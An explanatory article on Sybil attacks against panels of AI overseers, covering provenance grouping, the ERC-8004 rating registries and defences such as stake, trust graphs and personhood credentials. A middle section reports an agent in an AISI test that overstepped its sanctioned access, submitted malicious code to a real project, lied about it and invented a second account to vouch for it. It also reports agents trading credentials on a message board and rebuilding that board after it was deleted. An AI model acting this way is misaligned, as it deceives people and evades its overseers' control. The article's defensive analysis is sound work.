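# Grouping AI overseers by provenance to resist Sybil attacks

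## What is a Sybil attack on a group of overseers?

In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many identities to try to gain more influence over a shared decision than one party should have. In systems of AI agents (programs that let a language model plan steps, use tools and react to the results), the shared decision is often a verdict by several overseers on an agent's work. A party that can pose as most of the overseers controls the verdict. One defence is to group the overseers by provenance, meaning where they and their reports come from, and to count groups instead of individual overseers.

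An overseer is any person, model or agent whose rating, vote or report on another agent's work counts toward a decision. Papers on the subject also call overseers judges, raters, reviewers, critics or jurors.

### Why systems have several overseers

Software companies already run such groups. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that inspects nearly every code change at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The agents search for bugs in parallel, filter out false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity, but a human still decides whether to approve the change. Anthropic's engineers had begun to write code faster than their colleagues could read it. After the company introduced the agents, the share of changes that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

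Other designs let the overseers decide. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), committees of language models vote on generated SQL, a database query language, and accept code only when every judge agrees. Some groups are open to strangers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a public registry where clients rate the agents they have dealt with.

Besides spreading the work, designers add overseers because they expect a group to be right more often than one judge. The classic argument for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out in modern form. The theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, meaning that learning whether one is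 right tells you nothing about the others. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of nine about 90%. The group does better only because its members make mistakes on different questions, so those who are wrong on any one question are usually outnumbered.

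Designers of AI panels likewise expect models from different companies, with different training data, to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this expectation and found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Voters who never speak to each other are not necessarily independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Two jurors in separate rooms will tend to be wrong together if they heard the same lying witness, learned the same faulty method, or sat through the trial in the same heat. Secret ballots and separate rooms stop one vote from influencing another, but they don't remove a common cause that affects both.

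Suppose nine voters are each right 70% of the time, but five of them are copies of one voter. The five always agree, so they always form the majority, and the group is right 70% of the time. The other four can't change the result, even if they are independent. Anyone who assumes all nine are independent will expect the group to be right about 90% of the time, when it is only as accurate as a single voter.

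### One party, many identities

The name of the attack comes from computer networking. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research studied peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. Such a system protects itself against a bad machine by giving the same job to several machines. But it selects them by identity, such as a cryptographic key, and one machine can present many identities. A system that picks five identities for a job may therefore pick the same machine five times, which defeats the safeguard. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a "Sybil attack". His colleague Brian Zill had suggested the term, after F. R. Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

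The paper also gives a simple measure of the damage. If a system can survive a third of its identities being faulty, and each faulty participant can present ten identities, then the system can survive only one faulty participant in thirty. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, no large system can rule out the attack under realistic conditions.

A party, which Douceur called an entity, is the person, organisation or agent that actually controls one or more identities. An identity is only what is visible to the system, such as an account, a key or an agent's registered name. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety agents per person.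 A person may have honest reasons to run ninety agents, so the ratio alone does not prove an attack, but it becomes a problem when some process counts those agents as ninety separate opinions.

The words "actually controls" matter in the definition because the party need not have created the identities it uses. Reid and colleagues point out that an attacker can also take over agents that belong to others. Those agents still formally answer to their owners, but their votes count as the attacker's.

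Reid and colleagues also work through a case in which the overseers are raters. An agent with no track record registers many identities, which vouch for one another and build up clean histories. A cautious agent looking for a trustworthy business partner then consults the ratings and finds what seems to be a popular service with many independent endorsements. The ratings also include an honest warning from a real client, but the fake endorsements outnumber it. The attack exploits the rule that more endorsers mean more trust.

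Human fraudsters have long done the same with fake product reviews. With AI agents, the extra identities cost almost nothing. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, acknowledges that an adversary can start thousands of agents with a program. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists this as an open problem for agents on blockchains, where a single operator can spawn many agents that look independent to the system.

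### Same controller, same model, same evidence

Many overseers can effectively be one overseer if the same operator controls their accounts, if they run on the same model, or if they have read the same document. An overseer's provenance covers who runs it, which model it uses and which evidence it read. A provenance group is a set of overseers that a system treats as related because they share an operator, a model lineage or a source of evidence. Two models share a lineage if they are copies, or if developers made one from the other by further training.

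Sharing a controller is the most dangerous of these, because the controller can decide the votes. If one party writes the verdicts of five overseers, there is only one independent verdict, even if the overseers use different models and read different material.

Overseers that share a model have the same blind spots, even when nobody dictates their votes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured this effect in working agents, not judges. Two agents on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The effect also appeared when the agents never saw each other's output, so mistakes passing from one to the other cannot explain it. Models that are related but not identical can also make the same mistakes. In the data of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025),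 a Llama model and a related vision model gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

Overseers that have nothing else in common can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two sets of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In the first set, one analyst has reviewed the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed major suppliers. In the second set, the analysts give different and detailed arguments, but all of them drew on the same credit-rating report. Both sets produce three votes for default, but the second has a single evidence root, which is the original observation or document from which reports derive. If the rating is wrong, all three analysts in that set may be wrong too. AI agents can easily end up sharing an evidence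 root in this way. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) notes that agents on a team can inherit the same search result, and a large vote margin can then reflect a single mistake.

These relations cut across each other. Here are four imaginary reviewers of one code change:

| Reviewer | Operator | Model family | Evidence read |
|---|---|---|---|
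| A | Firm 1 | X | Test log |
| B | Firm 1 | Y | Source code |
| C | Firm 2 | X | Source code |
| D | Firm 3 | Y | Test log |

Grouping by operator puts A and B together and leaves C and D on their own, which makes three groups. Grouping by model family pairs A with C and B with D, while grouping by evidence pairs A with D and B with C. If the system merges any two reviewers that share anything, all four end up in one group, because A has something in common with each of the others. But C and D share nothing, so putting them together is a false merge, the error of treating unrelated overseers as related. If the system merges only reviewers that match in every column, it finds four groups and misses every relation in the table. No single grouping is correct, so a designer has to decide which relation matters for the decision at hand.

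*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes a similar division for auditors of AI agents. It grades an auditor's independence by who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the audited agent share a model family or tools, and whether a third party can verify the evidence. The evidence grade concerns trustworthiness more than common origin. The paper also shows how weaknesses compound. It assumes that an auditing agent from the same family shares 90% of the audited agent's failures, and that an internal team reports what it finds with probability 0.6. It calculates from these assumptions that an internal audit would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see.

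Overseers can also be alike in ways besides controller, model and evidence, such as sharing a prompt. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families did not by itself make the judges' errors independent when they all used the same prompt.

### Attack and honest duplication

Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil when it adds no information to the reports already received. Such reports can come from an attacker or from honest retransmission. The analysts with the credit-rating report, for example, were not cheating. Often the system itself is responsible, because a coordinating program sends one source to several agents, or passes one agent's summary to the next, and then treats their agreement as confirmation.

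Paimon, the system for simulating materials in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), is a case that arises from honest design. A "critic committee" votes on each piece of work before the system accepts it. In the published version, the committee consists of two GPT-5 critics that read the same record of what the working agent did, so they share operator, model and evidence. A vote to reject from either critic sends the work back. A milder vote of "concern" does so only if more than half the committee casts it, which here means both critics.

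The critics are still useful. On one task, adding them raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95%. Language models also vary from run to run, so a second copy can catch a mistake that the first one missed. But both critics are likely to share GPT-5's blind spots, so two votes to pass are weaker evidence than two votes from unrelated reviewers.

A Sybil attack and honest duplication both distort the vote count, because the system treats each vote as new information when some votes are not. The builders of Paimon chose their critics, so they know the critics are duplicates and can discount their votes. By contrast, an attacker hides the connection between identities, creates as many as the rule requires, and uses them where they can decide the outcome. A method that works on honest duplicates may therefore fail against an attacker who has studied it.

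### Nine reviewers, two results

Suppose nine reviewers vote on a change to a program. One operator runs the five that approve it, and four unrelated parties each run one of the four that reject it. The result is 5 to 4 for approval if each reviewer gets a vote, but 4 to 1 against if each operator gets one.

Whether votes are independent greatly affects what they show about a change. Suppose an independent reviewer is right 80% of the time, whether the change is good or bad, and the change was equally likely to be either before the vote. Each independent vote then shifts the odds by a factor of four. If nine independent reviewers vote 5 to 4 for approval, the odds are 4 to 1 that the change is good. If the five approvals come from one operator and reflect a single opinion, they count as one vote against four, and the odds are 64 to 1 that the change is bad. If the operator would approve any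 code, its votes provide no information, and the four rejections make the odds 256 to 1 that the change is bad.

The operator's motives affect only that last step of the calculation. The calculation also assumes that the four rejecting reviewers are unrelated in every relevant way. If all four had relied on one faulty test log, they too would amount to nearly a single opinion, and the vote would be closer to 1 against 1.

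Changing the voting rule only partly helps. If approval must be unanimous, the four rejections block the change however many identities the operator adds. But a hostile reviewer then needs only one identity to block every good change. Unanimity also fails if the operator's identities can fill the whole panel. When the system draws three reviewers at random from the nine, 10 of the 84 possible panels consist entirely of the operator's identities, so the change passes without any outside review about one time in eight.

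## Has one party already posed as many reviewers in agent systems?

One party has posed as several reviewers at least once, and probably on a large scale. In July 2026, an AI agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, invented people on a code-sharing site to vouch for its own code. On ERC-8004, the public registry where clients rate agents, most reviewers shared the source of their first money with other reviewers. AISI knows that one agent controlled the accounts because it could read the agent's transcripts, whereas common control on the registry is inferred only from payments.

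### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard meant to help an agent judge a stranger before doing business with it. It runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Anyone can create a blockchain address without giving a name and write to the ledger for a small fee. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two cheaper chains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a few days later.

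The identity registry gives each agent a number, a token that its owner can transfer, and a link to a file describing the agent's services. In the reputation registry, clients leave feedback consisting of a number, labels such as "uptime" and, optionally, a link to evidence that the transaction took place. The standard also provides for a validation registry, where independent validators would record the results of checks such as rerunning an agent's work. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working validation registry on the three chains, so client feedback was the only evidence of quality that the standard supplied.

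For this study, Xihan Xiong of Imperial College London and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BSC and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback. Few of the agents seem to have offered services. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description listing at least one service. Reviewers rated many of the others anyway. Of the 28,592 agents with ratings on Base, 11,800 had no link to any description when the study period ended, so it is hard to see how a client would have found and used them.

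### Tracing reviewers by their first funder

A new address normally can't rate anyone until somebody sends it some of the chain's own currency to pay the fee. The researchers used this first payment as a clue to who controls the address.

1. For each reviewer, they found the first address that had sent it the chain's currency.
2. They followed these payments back to a root. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same tree, with A at its root.
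3. They joined trees across chains. If one address first funded a reviewer on Ethereum and another reviewer on Base, both reviewers went into the same group.
4. They left out funders that are smart contracts (programs stored on the blockchain), which they regarded as infrastructure.
5. They flagged the reviewers in these shared groups as Sybils and recalculated each agent's rating without them.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
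|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with some flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

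On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers were a large majority but wrote less than half of the feedback. On BSC, they were only 45 of 76 addresses but wrote nearly all of the feedback there. Ignoring the flagged reviewers on BSC or Base would leave no information about most of the rated agents.

Among agents that still had some feedback after the removal, the median change in score was a fall of 11.0 points on Ethereum, a rise of 9.1 on BSC and almost nothing on Base. The fall on Ethereum is consistent with the flagged reviewers giving fake praise. It was larger, at 15.9 points, among agents that offered a service, which have the most to gain from a good score. The rise on BSC doesn't fit this explanation, because the flagged reviewers there were harsher than the others.

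All these changes are hard to interpret because the registry sets no common scale for scores. Under the label "reachable", most reviewers on Ethereum enter 1 for yes, while scores under other labels go up to 100. Removing a few records can therefore shift an average just by changing the mix of scales.

### Why a ban on rating oneself fails

The only rule against abuse that the reputation registry enforces is that an agent's owner and authorised operators may not rate it. The software checks only the address that submits the rating, so an owner can create another address, send it a little money and rate the agent from there. Because a ban of this kind applies to an identity rather than the party behind it, it deters only parties for whom a new identity costs more than a good rating is worth.

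On Base, the typical rating costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent there, among those whose payments the researchers could trace, had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating.

The number of ratings an attacker needs depends on how many the agent already has. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, and the maximum rating is 100, the attacker must add *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up, to raise the average to a target *t*. An agent with 20 ratings that average 85 needs 10 more perfect ones to reach 90, which would cost less than three cents in fees on Base. Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings, and the average per rated agent is 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. The researchers calculated that a single perfect rating was enough to bring the median agent to 90, based on labels that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100.

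The registry doesn't limit scores to 100, so even a long record doesn't protect an agent. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and an attacker with only one identity could reduce that average to zero with a single rating of about −155,000. The registry also doesn't limit how often a reviewer may rate the same agent, and one reviewer on Base did so 1,181 times. Detecting Sybils would help little here unless the designers also limited what each identity can do.

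The standard's designers knew that a plain average of all ratings is open to Sybil attacks. They expected users to choose which reviewers to count, with help from outside services that assess reviewers, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that these services do not exist yet. The paper recommends extending the ban on self-rating to every address that shares the owner's source of funds, and capping the combined influence of addresses that share a source. Schemes that tie every agent to an accountable owner address the same weakness.

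Another remedy would be to accept ratings only from paying customers. At present, at least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain comes with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The little evidence that exists does not distinguish flagged reviewers from the rest. On Base, flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of the 770 records with a reviewer-declared payment proof, and the same share of the records with no evidence. According to the study, this is because the registry never checks the proofs, so a reviewer can enter anything.

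### How far the flags can be trusted

That equal rate could also mean the flag is poor at identifying fake reviews. The study's appendix reports that 669 feedback records on Base cite a payment code that matches a real payment on the blockchain. All but one of those payments went into a single escrow account, which holds a client's money until the work is done. So most of the declared proofs referred to real payments, although the researchers could not match the payments to particular agents. The funding data fit two explanations. The flagged reviewers may have paid for services they controlled, to make their ratings look genuine, or they may have been real customers who got their first currency from the same platform.

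Nobody has a list of the true Sybils on these chains, so the error rate of the flags is unknown. The rule could wrongly merge strangers who buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to their own addresses, because the exchange's wallet is then the first funder of thousands of people. The study describes an exclusion for smart contracts but none for exchanges, whose wallets can be ordinary addresses. Following payments back to a root makes this worse, because one exchange wallet at the root can join many otherwise separate groups. Platforms that set up accounts for their users could have the same effect. The study found an account associated with a platform called Nookplot that received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. If a platform like this also sends its users their first currency, the rule will group them all as one party.

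The method also produces false splits, and it misses the most obvious Sybil pattern in the study. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer addresses through a smart contract, which puts them outside the flagging rule. Each of the 80 gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them were never active again. The researchers found this group only by separately tracing contracts back to the people or programs that had called them. Because the flags err in both directions, the true percentages could be higher or lower than the headline ones.

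The behaviour of particular groups is more convincing than the percentages. On BSC, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents. That is about three quarters of all the feedback on the chain, and 6,295 of the records appeared within 24 hours. Unrelated customers of an exchange are unlikely to behave like this. So it is fairly safe to conclude that very few parties supply most of the ratings on BSC, even if 59.2% is the wrong figure for flagged reviewers. The evidence for Ethereum is weaker. The rule flagged about 450 reviewers there, but the group that the study describes in detail has only nine, who rated three agents 90 times and nearly always gave 100. For most of the others, the main evidence is how they were funded. It would help to know how many ordinary users of each chain the same rule flags.

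Regular behaviour is also better evidence of automation than of deceit. A monitoring service might honestly rate thousands of agents from 20 addresses, which would be duplication but not a Sybil attack. Many of the labels on Base do concern routine checks such as contract risk. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments in open agent markets, repeats the study's percentages but describes the flagged reviewers only as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns", which is a better description. The study also did not try to establish whether the ratings led anyone to lose money.

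### An agent that invented its supporters

In the AISI case, there is no doubt who controlled the accounts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing how well seven models could solve hacking exercises in simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of 43 runs, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of 35 runs. AISI warns against reading the 19 actions as separate incidents, since most were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

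In that effort, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. According to Reuters (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a public warning. The agent denied that the code was malicious, then used a second account, in the name of a fictitious engineer, to say it was clean. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report, which shows that the agent wanted this comment to pass for independent feedback. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification".

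Two accounts are a very small Sybil attack compared with the groups on ERC-8004. But a maintainer has little reason to trust an author's assurances about their own code, and a single reviewer who seems independent can make the code look checked. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. Both checks supported him. The maintainer agreed and refused the change "for security reasons".

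If the maintainer had counted accounts, the agent would have won by two to one. Demir won because anyone could settle the question by examining the code, without knowing who was behind each account. Claude recognised the malicious code even though it and Mythos 5 come from the same developer. This is a single example, though, and Demir already suspected the code when he asked.

Demir believed he was dealing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him. AISI had noticed the agent's activity through unusual network traffic leaving its own systems, not through anything suspicious about the accounts. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

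### The test conditions and how to read them

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. The public cannot use the models in this configuration. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means, though agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. Nobody told the agent either to deceive people or not to. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It cautioned in August that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, that it could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that it did not know when the agent understood that its targets were real.

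The last of these caveats is now a weaker excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The effect was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic, in its own assessment, also considered the behaviour severe.

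Outside experts disagree about how much the incident reveals about the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to the idea that the agent went rogue: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have taken routes their operators had not authorised, which suggests that the problem is hard to train away. This disagreement matters less for Sybil attacks, because a person who wants fake reviewers can ask for them, and the incident shows that a current model can create them and argue through them without step-by-step guidance. But 122 runs of a hacking exercise can't show how often a model would do so unasked in ordinary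 work.

### Several agents behind one account

In the same incident, several agents also acted in turn under one name, the reverse of a Sybil attack. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, with directions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts.

A system that treats a shared account as one continuous actor will credit or blame the present user for what earlier users did. If it has suspended one agent for misconduct but left the account open, the next agent can carry on under the same name. Shared accounts also make votes harder to count, because two reports from one account may come from agents that worked separately. In the AISI case, the agents at least had a common operator. On ERC-8004, the operator may change too, because an agent's identity is a transferable token with the feedback attached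 to it. A buyer of the token acquires a reputation that someone else earned or paid for.

### Public platforms and company panels

Both cases happened on platforms open to strangers. A new identity cost little or nothing, a party's praise for its own work did not count, and the platform did not check whether supporters were independent of the party they supported. Under these conditions, a dishonest party has reason to create its own supporters.

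A company that assembles its own panel of AI overseers knows which ones it set up, like the builders of Paimon, and an outsider can't join the panel by paying a fee. The flag rates from ERC-8004 therefore don't show how often one party secretly controls several of a company's internal reviewers. AISI's agents did run on the institute's own machines, but they invented their supporters on a public website and did not infiltrate any panel overseeing them.

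An agent inside a company would more likely have to take over existing reviewers or obtain their credentials. Some evidence suggests that agents can share credentials. Scientific American reports that OpenAI agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face used one of OpenAI's internal systems as a message board to exchange credentials and assignments over several weeks. After OpenAI deleted the board and revoked the credentials, the agents set up a new board by another method. They were sharing work on attacks, though, not posing as reviewers of one another's work.

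## Can identities be made scarce or tied to a responsible party?

A system can make identities harder to obtain, and it can rely on an outside authority to tie each one to a person or company. Without an authority, it has no practical way to be sure that two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties. Current proposals for agent identity would record who owns an agent, but they would do little to stop one party from registering as several owners.

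### Douceur's argument

A system can get information about a stranger from a trusted authority, from its own tests or from its other members. Douceur asked what a system can do without the authority. He assumed unusually good conditions for the defender, such as a network that delivers every message to everyone within a fixed time, so his negative results also apply to real networks, where conditions are worse.

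A test can show that two identities belong to different machines only if the task is too much for one machine. Douceur described three tests of this kind:

- The system broadcasts a request and accepts only the identities that reply within a short time.
- The system sends each identity a large block of unique data that can't be compressed. It then asks for excerpts, to check that all the identities are storing their blocks at once.
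- The system sends each identity a random number *y*. The identity must find *x* and *z* such that a hash of all three (a scrambled summary that nobody can predict without calculating it) ends in a set number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes one calculation.

All three tests fail when resources are unequal. The weakest honest member must be able to pass each test, so a party with ρ times that member's resources can pass as ρ identities. If a laptop can barely solve a puzzle in time, a party with the computing power of 1,000 laptops can pose as 1,000 reviewers. Making the puzzle harder would exclude the laptop before the attacker.

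If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can create any number of identities by using the same machine to pass each test in turn. An open registry has this weakness because reviewers can join at any time. The storage test partly avoids it, since the system can keep asking for excerpts and drop any identity that fails. But honest members would then have to give up most of their storage for as long as they stayed.

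Vouching by existing members doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs *q* members to vouch for it, an attacker who controls *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. With *q* = 3, a single attacker with the resources of four minimally equipped machines can do this.

An attacker can fool even honest vouchers if the vouchers run their tests at different times. With one ordinary machine, the attacker can divide the honest members into sets of *q* and show a different identity to each set in turn, so that every identity has *q* honest vouchers. In a system with 100 honest members and *q* = 5, the attacker gets 20 identities.

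Without an authority, a system could therefore exclude Sybils only if its members had nearly equal resources, it tested all of them at the same time, and it required more members to vouch for an identity than there were dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale. His argument doesn't apply to a company that installs its own panel of reviewers, because the company is then the authority.

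Some systems implicitly rely on an authority. For instance, a system that tells machines apart by internet address depends on the bodies that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that a seemingly unrelated change in how those bodies allocate addresses can remove the system's protection against Sybil attacks.

Later designs either put a price on each identity or bring back some form of authority:

| Approach | What an attacker needs for more influence | Status |
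|---|---|---|
| Computation | Hardware and electricity | In use for blockchains such as Bitcoin |
| Stake | Capital, often recoverable | In use for blockchains such as Ethereum |
| Trust graph | Trust links with honest users | Research protocols |
| Personhood credential | Other people's credentials, or a mistake by the issuer | In use for people |
| Agent identifier tied to an owner | More owner identities | Prototypes and paper designs |

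### Computation and stake

In proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, a participant's influence over the ledger is proportional to its computing power. In proof of stake, which Ethereum uses, influence is proportional to the currency the participant has locked up. Both methods allow any number of identities but make extra ones pointless, because 100 units of stake carry the same weight in one account as they do spread across 100.

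Weighting votes in proportion to stake is useful for maintaining a ledger, but less so for judging an agent's work, because the verdict then reflects the reviewers' wealth and a rich party can win without any Sybils. Giving each reviewer one vote for a minimum deposit instead lets a party gain votes by splitting its stake across accounts. So does a rule that some designers use to restrain the wealthy, in which votes grow with the square root of the stake. One account with 100 units then has 10 votes, but 100 accounts with one unit each have 100 votes.

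How much protection a deposit gives also depends on how long it lasts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, define *C*(*s*, *T*) as the least an attacker must spend to hold the influence of *s* ordinary participants for *T* rounds. They consider resources with four properties:

1. The owner can divide the resource among identities.
2. Total influence depends only on the total amount, not on how the owner divides it.
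3. The owner can use it again in the next round.
4. The owner can move it from one identity to another.

Stake has all four. If *r* is the minimum amount per identity and *h* is the cost of coordinating the identities, then *C*(*s*, *T*) is at most *sr* + *h*. If *h* is small, the cost per identity per round falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows. If each identity must instead spend a new *r* in every round and can't pass it on, the attacker pays at least *srT*.

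Suppose a review system requires a $10 deposit from each reviewer. An attacker who wants five reviewers on 1,000 decisions ties up $50, or one cent per vote, and may get it back. If each reviewer had to spend $10 on every decision, the same votes would cost $50,000. But an honest reviewer would also have to spend $10,000, without the attacker's chance to profit from a false verdict.

Maleki and colleagues say their theorem shows that a fixed amount of such a resource can give an attacker arbitrarily large influence. The proof doesn't support this, because the bound *sr* + *h* still doubles when the attacker wants twice as many identities. The theorem shows only that the attacker doesn't have to keep expending resources.

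They say that resources such as a person's attention in real time and programs bound to particular devices do impose a recurring cost. A limit on how often each account can vote does not impose one, since the attacker can open more accounts. The recurring monetary cost may also be small. A party that already owns 50 phones pays almost nothing for each phone's next signature.

A system could also confiscate the deposits of reviewers who vote dishonestly. But to identify them, it would need another way to establish the right verdict, and it probably relies on reviewers because it doesn't have one.

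Scarce resources don't guarantee separate control either. According to Maleki and colleagues, the four largest mining pools have routinely held over half of Bitcoin's computing power, and one staking service, Lido, controlled about 30% of all staked Ethereum currency in 2023. The resources may belong to thousands of people, but a few operators coordinate their use.

### Trust between people

Trust-graph methods make relationships the scarce resource. An attacker can create many accounts quickly, but persuading many people to trust them is harder. If we draw each user as a point and each trusting relationship as a link, the Sybils form a large region joined to the honest users by only a few links, called attack edges.

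Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006), in *SybilGuard*, turned this into a protocol that needs no central map of the network. It works as follows:

1. Each user makes a fixed random pairing between incoming and outgoing links, so a route that arrives by a given link always leaves by the same one.
2. Each user traces a long route through the network by these pairings. In a simulated network of a million users, the route has about 2,000 steps.
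3. A user deciding whether to accept a stranger checks whether their two routes cross. Two long routes among honest users almost always do, for the same reason that two people in a modest crowd often share a birthday.
4. A Sybil's route has to pass through an attack edge to reach the honest region. All routes that pass through the same edge in the same direction merge, so they reach the checking user's route by the same link.
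5. The checking user puts all strangers who arrive by the same link into one group, and accepts at most one stranger for each possible number of steps.

With *g* attack edges and routes of *w* steps, at most *g* groups contain Sybils, and each has at most *w* members. A user who picks one member from each of 2*g* + 1 groups therefore gets an honest majority, without needing to know which groups contain Sybils. With ten attack edges, 21 groups are enough.

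This was an early form of counting groups instead of individuals. It can also wrongly merge two honest strangers who arrive by the same link. It doesn't account for the model or evidence each reviewer uses, so 21 honest reviewers from 21 groups may still share one language model's blind spots.

SybilGuard accepts up to about 2,000 Sybils per attack edge, so an attacker could outnumber a million honest users with only 500 trust links to them. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduces the number to about ten per edge in the same simulated network, so the attacker would need nearly 100,000 links. SybilLimit's guarantee also holds up to about 100,000 attack edges, compared with about 15,000 for SybilGuard. For *n* honest users, the number of accepted Sybils per edge grows with √*n* log *n* in SybilGuard and with log *n* in SybilLimit. Yu and colleagues also proved that every method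 of this type must accept at least a constant number per edge, which leaves little room for improvement.

Both protocols assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, meaning that someone who follows links at random soon reaches any part of it, wherever they started. A close community with few outside links breaks this assumption and looks like a Sybil region. When SybilGuard appeared, nobody had tested the assumption on real networks. For SybilLimit, Yu and colleagues tested it on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and DBLP, a database of computer science publications. They found that random walks of 10 to 20 steps were long enough, even though the networks contained visible communities.

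Li, Mittal and colleagues later objected that the assumption may be too optimistic and that attackers can talk their way into social networks. In a survey run through a Facebook application, users did not trust all of their online contacts, so a friend link indicates less trust than the protocols require. *SoK*, a survey by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, connects these defences to the theory of random walks. In its simulations on a real network, the defences did badly when each Sybil had several links to honest users, a pattern that researchers have found in many actual Sybils.

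The two assumptions also conflict to some extent. A network where people readily befriend strangers is likely to mix fast, but it is easy for an attacker to enter. Language models probably make this worse, since one party can now carry on thousands of friendly conversations at once. If trust links cost a dollar each, SybilLimit would allow about ten fake reviewers per dollar.

### Proof of a distinct person

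A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. World ID, a personhood credential developed by the company Tools for Humanity, is already available. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the image into a code. The system checks whether the code is already registered, and the person can later prove membership without revealing the code. Human Passport, also in use, combines several credentials as evidence that the holder is a unique person.

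Other projects do not use a biometric register. At a pseudonym party, everyone who wants a token attends a physical event at the same time. Encointer, a digital currency project, has small groups meet simultaneously at randomly chosen places. These methods come close to meeting two of Douceur's conditions, because everyone is tested at once and has exactly one body. But they are considerably inconvenient, and the groups must trust one another not to issue extra tokens.

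Idena, a blockchain network, holds its test online, and all participants solve picture puzzles within the same two-minute period. This limits each person to about one account, but only while the puzzles remain hard for AI. Once a model can solve them, one person can have as many accounts as they have copies of the model.

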